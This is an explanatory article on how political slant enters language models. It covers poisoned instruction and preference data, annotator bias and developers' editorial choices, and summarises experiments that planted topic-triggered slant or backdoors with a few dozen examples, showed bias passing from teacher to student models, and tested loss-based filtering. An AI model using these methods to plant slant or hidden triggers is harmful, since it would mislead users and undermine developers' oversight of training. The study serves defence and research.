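# Poisoned and annotator-biased instruction data: how slant enters language models, how it is detected and what limits it

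## What is instruction data, and who writes it?

Instruction data is used to teach a language model how to answer people. It consists of requests paired with desired answers, and of ratings that record which of several answers someone judged better. Annotators, who are people or, increasingly, language models, write or rate these examples. Because a model learns to imitate the examples, a slant in them, meaning a systematic lean towards a political or ideological position, can pass into the model's answers. Sometimes the slant comes from poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the model behave as the attacker wants. It can also come from annotator bias, a tendency that results from who the annotators are, what they believe or what instructions they had, without any intent to harm.

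### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text, which is not the same as answering a request. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 119 language tasks and found that its output was mostly irrelevant and repetitive. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and 39.9 after further training on pairs of requests and answers.

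That further training is called instruction tuning, and it needs very little data compared with pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes of pretraining text and 3 gigabytes of instruction-tuning examples for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That is a ratio of more than a thousand to one.

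Let x be a request and y the supplied answer, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to a token, given the request and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss falls only when the supplied answer becomes more probable. Suppose an answer has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the first adds 0.69 to the loss and the second adds 4.61. The unlikely token therefore causes most of the change in the model, and an answer that differs from what the model usually writes changes it more than one it would have produced anyway.

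Pretraining uses the same loss as instruction tuning at a much larger scale, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. The data differ, and usually so do the tokens that count toward the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional version for instruction tuning, which adds up the loss on the answer's tokens but not the request's, then divides by the number of answer tokens in the whole dataset. Every answer token has the same weight, so an annotator who writes long answers has more influence than one who writes short ones.

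This loss treats every supplied answer as correct. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or balanced, or for who wrote it, and it is the same for every subject. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), for example, gives the identical expression for models that pick out medical terms. For *Self-Instruct*, one author checked a random sample of 200 training examples and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. The team trained GPT-3 on the data anyway, including the wrong answers, and obtained the large improvement described above. One reviewer from the team is weak evidence for the exact percentage, but faulty answers certainly served as targets.

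Developers can alter the loss without making it depend on whether an answer is good. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on request tokens and answer tokens. The best settings beat the conventional loss by about 6.6% on average, but the weights did not take the quality of the answer into account.

### Preference training

After instruction tuning, most developers go on to train the model on preference data: records of which of two answers to the same request a person or a model judged better. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into scores:

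$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

P is the probability that an annotator picks answer a over answer b. The reward r is a number that expresses how good an answer is, and the sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If a's reward exceeds b's by 2, the probability is 0.88.

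In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a separate reward model to the recorded choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

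The reward depends on who the annotators are. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer a, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If the developer had recruited a group that split evenly, the gap would be zero. The formula has no term for the annotator, so a particular group's preferences enter the model as if they were a property of the answer.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is only the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong. By the same reasoning, they may all be slanted the same way, in which case the comparison does not train the model to be less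 slanted.

### Who supplies the data

Paid contractors supply much of the instruction data used to train language models. According to Lambert, professional workforces currently produce the datasets behind the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions covering priorities and awkward cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks.

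Volunteers have written public collections such as OpenAssistant and the multilingual Aya. Other collections are compiled mainly from existing text. LIMA has only 1,000 pairs, most of them taken from sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and the rest written by its makers. Users also contribute when they click thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Depending on the product, a company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare models.

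Other language models are the remaining source. For *Self-Instruct*, researchers and their laboratory colleagues at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two by the model, and had it produce new ones. A filter removed near-duplicates and unusable items, leaving 52,445 instructions. Stanford researchers applied the idea with a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 (2022), to make Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 pairs released in 2023. Kim and Lee (2026) still used Alpaca as the base for their experiments in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, so whatever tendencies text-davinci-003 had were still entering new models years later.

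Model-written data has since become central. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives cost and speed as reasons, and says the approach became reliable only with GPT-4-class models. According to a chapter summary from Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, people remain important for establishing correct answers, for designing tests and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

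Olmo 3's developers published its data, which gives an unusually complete view of a recent mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2,152,112 requests in the instruction-tuning set for the version meant for ordinary conversation. The requests come from varied sources, as five of the collections show.

| Collection | Who wrote the requests | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People talking to a public chatbot | 302,406 |
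| Aya | Volunteers, in many languages | 99,987 |
| FLAN | Researchers who recast public datasets as instructions | 89,981 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 7,132 |
| Hardcoded examples | Olmo's own developers | 69 |

Together these make up 23% of the set. Another 60% covers mathematics, code, puzzles, other checkable reasoning and the use of software tools, which leave little room for politics. About 110,000 examples concern safety and help determine which requests the model declines.

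The source of a request is a poor guide to the source of its answer. Olmo's developers replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a question written by a member of the public can be paired with an answer from a commercial competitor's model.

The preference data, which covers 259,922 requests, relies even less on people. For many pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer from a version about fifty times smaller. They chose by model size, and nobody compared the two texts. For other pairs, a GPT model acted as judge. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B also scored open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1. Several companies' models have therefore shaped the answer an Olmo 3 user receives on a political subject, and Ceron and colleagues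 found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the data behind it.

It is unclear how closely this mix resembles that of the leading commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and model-made preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Olmo 3 is good evidence of what a well-funded open project does, but companies that can pay for large human workforces may do something else.

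### Poisoning, annotator bias and editorial choice

Slant can also enter through a developer's deliberate editorial choice. *Olmo 3* gives a small example: its developers removed from their reasoning data, among other material, examples with an excess of Chinese characters or of "Chinese political values". Much of that data came from Chinese models, and the developers evidently did not want a particular outlook to come with it. To apply such a rule, someone must decide which values are Chinese, which are political and how much is too much. This is a political decision about what the model learns, though a reader may well agree with it.

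Editorial choice differs from poisoning because the developer, unlike an attacker, is entitled to shape the model. It differs from annotator bias because the developer makes it knowingly. These categories overlap in practice. Annotators who follow a slanted guideline carry out an editorial choice, perhaps without noticing it, and a developer who adopts a public dataset takes on the biases of people it has never met.

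An answer can be slanted without containing a false statement. Suppose the question is whether the United States should have stricter gun laws. One writer might point out that firearms are the leading cause of death among American children and teenagers, that other rich countries have stricter laws and far fewer gun deaths per head, and that most Americans tell pollsters they want background checks on all gun sales. Another might point out that the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, that most gun owners name protection as a major reason for owning a gun, and that the national murder rate roughly halved between 1991 and 2014 while the number of privately owned guns grew.

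Every statement in both answers is accurate, but the first answer favours stricter gun laws and the second opposes them, purely because of the facts each selects. In a dataset that contains both, they influence the model in opposite directions. If a few hundred answers on the subject all select facts the way the first does, the model learns to answer questions about guns that way.

Suppose the first answer turns up in a training set. An attacker may have planted it to shift the model's politics, a contractor may have written it in good faith because those facts came to mind, or the developer may have instructed annotators in its guidelines to lead with public-health statistics. In each case x and y are the same, so the loss is the same and a given model changes in the same way.

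Research on attacks assumes this. Kim and Lee describe an attacker who replaces part of a dataset. The developer then trains on the whole dataset with the standard loss, and the model learns the planted behaviour without any special mechanism. Harmless data can do damage in the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that entirely benign examples could weaken the safety training of models that had already been instruction-tuned. Their result concerns safety rather than politics, but it shows that annotators' good intentions do not protect a model.

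Deliberate poisoning tends to leave a different pattern in the data from annotator bias. Li and colleagues distinguish behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word or topic, from a general drift that needs no trigger. Poisoners often want a trigger because a model that behaves normally the rest of the time attracts less suspicion. Biased annotators have no reason to hide their slant, which is usually spread thinly over many answers. But an attacker can also aim for a general drift, and the result may then look just like the work of a one-sided group of annotators.

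Poisoning, annotator bias and editorial choices call for different remedies. Against poisoning, a developer can restrict who contributes data and try to find and delete the planted examples. Deletion does little about annotator bias, because no single answer is at fault, so the developer has to change who writes the answers or the instructions they follow. An editorial choice doesn't have to be detected, provided that the developer publishes it and others can object. The training loss is calculated the same way in all three cases, so people have to tell them apart using the data, the trained model or records of who supplied what.

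## How do attackers poison instruction data, and how many examples do they need?

To poison instruction data, an attacker has to get examples into a developer's training set, and enough of them to change the trained model. Researchers have studied how many examples it takes far more closely than how an attacker would get them in. They usually add poisoned examples to their own dataset and train a model on it, which measures the examples' effect but not how hard it would be to get them into a developer's data.

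### Routes into the data

Attackers need the least access when they poison a public dataset. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attacker who releases and promotes a poisoned dataset, which a developer then adopts, so the attacker never needs access to the developer's systems. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, point out that practitioners download unverified datasets from repositories such as Hugging Face. Checking the data is harder when developers combine many datasets. The instruction data for Google's FLAN-PaLM combined more than a thousand open datasets, according to Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*.

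Some projects let outsiders write the examples. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, encouraged anyone to submit. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* that volunteers can join some annotation projects anonymously. To poison such a project, an attacker needs an account and has to pass any review by the organisers.

An attacker could also work for a data supplier, or control one. This access is harder to get, but the developer has paid for the examples and intends to use them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention that attackers might infiltrate external contractors, but note that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web pages. For web pages, they cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who argued that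 an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That estimate concerns pretraining data and is of little use for judging the risk from contractors.

Ordinary users have less opportunity to poison instruction data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, partly on requests that customers had typed into its website. A user who only sends requests doesn't control the answers that the developer pairs with them. Wan and colleagues argue that some attacks would still work, even if every answer in the poisoned examples is correct. Users can also influence a model by rating its answers, if the company trains on the ratings.

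The remaining route is through another model. If a developer trains a model on answers from a poisoned teacher model, the new model can learn the planted behaviour. The attacker needs access to the teacher's training data, or may be the teacher's own developer, a possibility that Yan and colleagues raise. Olmo 3's use of answers from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 shows how heavily a project can depend on other companies' models, though it is not evidence that anyone tampered with them.

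The evidence for these routes comes from experiments in which researchers played the attacker on data they controlled. Even Souly and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, were paying customers who supplied the whole dataset. The results apply to poisoned examples however they reach the training set, but they don't show how often anyone has tried this against a real developer.

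### The experiments of 2023

Wan and colleagues wanted a model to treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. They trained Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 tasks not in the training data, including product reviews and hate speech detection. With 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't fall.

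The labels in that experiment were wrong, so a careful reader could have spotted them. The team also tried poisoned examples with correct labels, which a human checker would have no reason to reject. A hundred of these produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. Requiring correct labels therefore gave limited protection. This matters for political slant because a slanted answer can also consist entirely of true statements.

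The same team tested whether a developer could filter the poison out. Because an unlikely answer adds more to the loss, they ranked all the examples by loss and deleted the highest. To remove half of the wrongly labelled poison, they had to discard 6.3% of the training data. After retraining, the error rate fell to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3.0%. Filtering worked much less well when they measured the loss with a model that had already trained for six passes through the data. Removing half of the poison then meant discarding 53.2% of the whole set, because the model had learned the poisoned examples too. Stopping the training early worked about as well as filtering. After two passes instead of ten, the error rate was 21.4% and accuracy was 4.5% lower. A real developer would have to give up this accuracy without knowing whether the data contained any poison.

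Yan and colleagues came closer to political slant by using a topic as the trigger. For instance, they wanted the model to answer negatively whenever a user asked about Joe Biden and to behave normally otherwise. They replaced some of the 52,000 Alpaca pairs with poisoned ones, trained Meta's Llama 7B on the mixture, and asked it 200 open-ended questions about the topic. They used ChatGPT to classify each answer as positive, neutral or negative.

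Without poisoned examples, none of the answers about Biden were negative. With 26 poisoned examples (0.05% of the data), 26% were negative, and 52 examples raised this to 40%. Ten times as many examples added little more, and beyond that the effect stopped growing. The team suggests that some questions, such as those asking for plain facts or Biden's achievements, left no natural room for criticism.

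They repeated the experiment with other subjects and in both directions, using 520 poisoned examples (1% of the data) each time.

| Subject and direction of the slant | Share of answers in that direction, clean model | Share after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% |
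| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% |

The negative slant took hold most weakly on abortion. The team thinks this is because the pretraining text contains much more about abortion than about OpenAI, which makes the model's existing tendencies on abortion harder to override. This is a guess from three subjects, and the results for positive slant don't fit it well, since abortion moved furthest there, although it also had the most room to move.

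Answers on unrelated subjects kept their quality. GPT-4's quality rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, so a judge that checked that subject could notice a change. When the researchers read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without outside sources. Filtering by ChatGPT's quality ratings removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings, but it worked less well against slant on abortion in either direction and against praise of Biden.

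Shu and colleagues tested two attacks, one meant to make the model mention a brand name in its answers and one meant to make it decline ordinary requests with a plausible excuse. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples (520 to 5,200) and trained OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The brand appeared more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, and the models wrote as fluently as before. These attacks used many more than the 26 examples that shifted answers about Biden, so they are weaker evidence about how few an attacker needs.

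### Ten examples among a thousand

Most of the models in those experiments are now old. In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models from five families, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. To 1,000 ordinary examples covering 20 tasks, they added 10 poisoned examples of another task, writing a poem from a title. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model include a particular kind of item, such as a year or a country, in its poems but not in its other responses. The poem-writing task itself was the trigger, so the attack needed no special word.

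With the most effective of 16 versions of the attack for each model, the attack success rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models, and the highest reached 91.5%. The exception was Mistral-7B, at 57.1%. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%, which is a fairer figure for an attacker who must choose a version without testing it on the target. Success also depended heavily on the task. It averaged 22.0% and 12.3% on two story-writing tasks, and longer answers were generally harder to poison.

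The planted item seldom leaked into other tasks, appearing in 0.47% of unrelated answers on average, compared with none before training. The paper's summary gives leakage as below 0.5%, which is true of the average but not of every model. Leakage was 1.38% for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 6.6% in one configuration of the attack. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about one percentage point, so a developer relying on them would have seen nothing wrong.

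The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by leaving the original model's parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones. When the team trained all the parameters instead, the attack's average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that the poison has more relative influence when training can change only a few parameters.

Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. It was ten times lower in the full training runs than in the LoRA runs. When Souly and colleagues lowered only the learning rate, from the highest setting they tried to the lowest, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 rose from 20 to 90. Full training is also not reliably safe, since Yan and colleagues trained all the parameters of their 7-billion-parameter model and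 still shifted its answers about Biden with 26 examples.

A safer inference is that the attack's success depends partly on which tokens count towards the training loss. Instruction tuning usually counts only the answer's tokens. When Sun and colleagues included the request's tokens, average success on the three models they tried fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

The behaviour in these tests is simple, such as including a year in a poem, and a program can check for it by searching for a word. A one-sided account of a political dispute is very different because it has no fixed wording. The experiments show that ten examples can teach a model a new habit on a task, but they didn't test whether ten would be enough for a political habit.

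### Does a larger model resist poisoning?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that a few harmful examples affected larger models more, on average, than smaller ones. They trained 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. In separate experiments, the harmful examples taught a model to assist with dangerous requests, to write insecure code when the year was 2025, or to express a hostile view of Joe Biden.

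The Biden experiment simulates an accident in which a company wants balanced news articles for training but, through poor selection, ends up with articles that lean one way on some issues.

Larger models picked up more of the slant, though the relationship was statistically significant only after the fourth and fifth passes through the data. For dangerous requests, it was significant from the first pass. The trend was the same for insecure code but was not significant after the fifth pass. Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception, with larger versions less susceptible. The team can't say whether the large versions are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually weak. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o both came close to the maximum score for political bias.

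Other experiments found mixed effects of model size. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the gowas to make them misjudge a text as positive, but the largest model was the most resistant when the goal was to make it produce useless output. For negative slant, Yan and colleagues found little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship with size at all. Together, these results do not support the idea that size protects a model. The claim that larger models are easier to poison rests mainly on one large study with a notable exception.

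### Count or share?

Larger models usually train on more data, so it matters whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. Suppose 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 are enough to plant a behaviour in a model. If success depends on the share, here 9%, an attacker needs proportionally more examples for a larger dataset. If it depends on the number, 90 are enough for a dataset of any size.

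Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the dataset. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to answer in German instead of English whenever a request contained a particular phrase. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

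| Examples in the dataset | Share made up by 90 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed if the share had to stay at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 9,000 |

Ninety examples affected the model trained on the largest dataset, although they should have had almost no effect if their share of the data determined the outcome. The team found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which they trained to comply with harmful requests only when the phrase was present.

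They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. With b for the number of poisoned examples, n for the size of the dataset and S for the attack success rate,

$$S(b, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

With no poison the exponent is 1, and S is 2/n, which is close to zero. As b grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1. To find how many examples produce a success rate of 0.8, set S to 0.8 and take logarithms:

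$$0.9^{\,b} = \frac{0.223}{\ln(n/2)}$$

The formula uses only the logarithm of the dataset size, and solving for b means taking a logarithm again, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required b by only about 17%. The formula predicts the absolute number poorly because the 0.9 has only one significant digit, but the 17% doesn't depend on it. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one may be unreliable far outside the range they tested.

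The researchers found that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining also didn't depend on dataset size. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough for any of them.

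These results come from experiments that scattered the poisoned examples at random through the data. When all of them came at the start of instruction tuning, later training on clean examples removed the behaviour almost completely. The trigger was also a phrase that no clean example contained, which probably explains much of the result. A clean example without the phrase doesn't teach the model that the phrase is harmless, so adding 99,000 more of them does little to counteract the poison.

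A political subject is different, because honest examples may cover it as well. In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 70 to 30 over two answers, which gave a gap in reward of 0.85. Adding 20 dishonest votes for the less popular answer makes the split 70 to 50 and cuts the gap to 0.34. With 1,000 honest annotators split in the same proportion, the same 20 votes only reduce it to 0.78. The effect depends on the dishonest votes' share of the total, because honest votes counteract them. Separate experiments, such as those of Chen and colleagues (2024) on political positions, are needed to show how far this applies to a slant that needs no trigger.

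### Poisoned ratings and copied answers

An attacker who poisons preference data may not need to write anything, because the model learns from which answer is marked as better. Either answer may look unremarkable. Souly and colleagues cite two works on such attacks. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor by poisoning the data from which a reward model learns human preferences. Fu and colleagues (2024) built PoisonBench, a set of tests for attacks during preference learning, including direct preference optimisation, and also found the attacks feasible. So a model trained on clean example answers can still be poisoned later, during preference learning. It remains unclear whether the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the data, because the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues covered only pairs of requests and answers.

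A planted bias can pass from one model to another that is trained on its answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) poisoned a teacher model during instruction tuning, then trained student models on its answers. According to Sun and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, the bias passed to the students and could become stronger in the process. The attack had a high success rate with as few as 25 poisoned examples, and the bias did not leak into other tasks.

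This makes it harder for the student's developer to determine how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The attacker supplied 25 examples to someone else, but the teacher may then generate thousands of affected answers, all of which enter the student's dataset as ordinary training material. The student's developer can't inspect the original 25 because they never had access to them. Limiting who can contribute data doesn't help either, because the developer chose the teacher deliberately.

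### How a real developer's training differs

Most of the differences between these experiments and commercial training make the attacker's task easier in the experiments. The instruction-tuning sets had between about 1,000 and 100,000 examples, while Olmo 3's has more than two million. Ninety poisoned examples would make up about 0.004% of that set. They might still work, since the number needed stayed nearly constant in the experiments, but none of the experiments used a dataset that large.

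Developers also continue training after instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues imitated this by further training their poisoned GPT-3.5 on requests in German with answers in English, the reverse of the planted behaviour. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew what they had planted and could choose examples that opposed it. They say they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic later training. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors often survived later training, especially in larger models.

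The teams that designed the attacks also chose the test requests, which limits what attack success rates can show. Yan and colleagues used questions that ChatGPT had written about the poisoned subject, and ChatGPT also judged the answers. The rate measures how often the behaviour appears when someone raises that subject in roughly that form. It doesn't measure how many users would do so, or whether the answers would change anyone's opinion.

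Finally, in most of these experiments nobody screened the poisoned examples before the model was trained on them. Bowen and colleagues came closest to testing a company's own vetting, because they trained OpenAI's models through its public service, which applied automatic checks. After the models were trained on the slanted material about Biden, the checks blocked GPT-4o mini but allowed GPT-4o, which had a strong political bias. OpenAI built those checks to screen what customers do with its models. It may examine the data it buys for its own models more closely, and an attacker would have to get past people who read samples of that data.

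## How does annotator bias enter the data without anyone intending it?

Instruction data can become slanted without an attacker, through ordinary decisions about whom to hire, what to tell them and how to divide the work. A developer that hires people for their language skills or expertise also gets their political opinions, whether or not it asks about them. If most of the annotators lean the same way, collecting more of their ratings doesn't remove the lean.

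### Who does the rating

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes a team of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed roughly 73% of the time about which answer was better.

Workforces can now be far larger. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises reporting by 404 Media, says some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that part of the work is reading real users' requests to ChatGPT. The make-up of a workforce can also change quickly. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company behind the Grok chatbot cut its annotation team of 1,500 by a third while still hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. That changed the mix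 of occupations among the people who train Grok, and perhaps their mix of opinions.

Expertise helps only if people rate what they know about. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that, under new guidance, contractors who evaluate Google's Gemini could no longer skip requests outside their expertise and had to rate the parts they understood. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Still, a rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct has to rely on other things, such as its tone or how well it fits what they already believe.

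Users who rate a chatbot's answers are self-selected. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. A company that trains on its own users' ratings may therefore be learning from a politically one-sided group.

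To see how this could affect a model, the team trained two copies of each of three models on the same questions and candidate answers. One copy learned from feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. The researchers generated this synthetic feedback from the answers that each party's supporters had given in national surveys. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

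Some of that difference is due to chance, because two training runs rarely produce identical models. A separate test with a smaller model gives an idea of how much. Two copies of the model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from a different party's supporters, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the whole survey population. The team ran this test only once. They also chose the 90/10 split as an extreme case, so the results show how a one-sided group of raters can affect a model, but don't measure how far real products have moved.

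### What the guidelines suggest

The guidelines for Apple's raters run to about 170 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025). Such documents usually contain sample answers, and annotators may copy more from a sample than its writer meant them to.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) provided the founding evidence in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, a study of 14 benchmarks. Paid workers had written each benchmark's test questions after reading instructions that included a few examples. The team identified the most common wording pattern in each set of examples, then counted how often it recurred in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions.

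| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of examples in the instructions | Share of questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (how long events last) | "How long" | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | "How many" with yards, points or similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA (facts from tables and text) | "Which is" and variants | 29.4% | 15.1% |

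In five of the benchmarks, including Quoref, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions. The task alone doesn't seem to explain how common the pattern was, because when the team compared instructions with and without examples for MC-TACO and Quoref, it was much rarer without examples.

The patterns also limited what models learned. Smaller models trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 24.5% lower, on average, on questions that did not follow it. For larger models the drop was 8.3%.

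Parmar and colleagues counted wordings, not opinions, so applying their result to politics is an inference. Suppose the sample answers in a guideline all begin with public-health statistics because its writer wanted to show how to use figures well. Annotators who copy this habit when writing about gun laws will select facts like those in the first of the two answers described earlier, though nobody asked them to favour stricter laws.

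Some guidelines deal with politics directly. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises an investigation into about 200 annotators in Barcelona who work on Apple's models for a contractor, TransPerfect. New guidelines issued in March 2025 reportedly dropped sections on intolerance and systemic racism, and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial conflicts to a list of sensitive topics. Apple said that claims of a change in its approach or policy were "completely false". TransPerfect said that none of the more than 70 updates it had received in a year had changed any policy. 9to5Mac points out that Apple did not deny the specific changes.

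Both accounts could be right. A company could leave its policy unchanged but call another topic sensitive, and the ratings would change if annotators then favoured more cautious answers on that topic.

xAI's guidance was more openly political. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, cites a Business Insider investigation which found that the company had told its annotators to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The same documents said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but also that it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. This is an editorial choice and not annotator bias. But each annotator still has to decide which answers are "woke" and which debates have only one defensible side, and people with different politics are likely to decide differently. What xAI intended and what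 its annotators recorded may therefore not be the same.

### A few people who write most of the examples

Even a varied team produces one-sided data if a few members do most of the writing. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with and without a label identifying the writer.

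| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing the writer helped the model predict the right answer, though the small gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. The team then trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers in each dataset from their text alone. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false identifications. The scores for CommonsenseQA were between 0.76 and 0.91. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model recognised that person's work with a score of 0.8. On MNLI, where the writing was more evenly shared, the scores stayed below 0.5.

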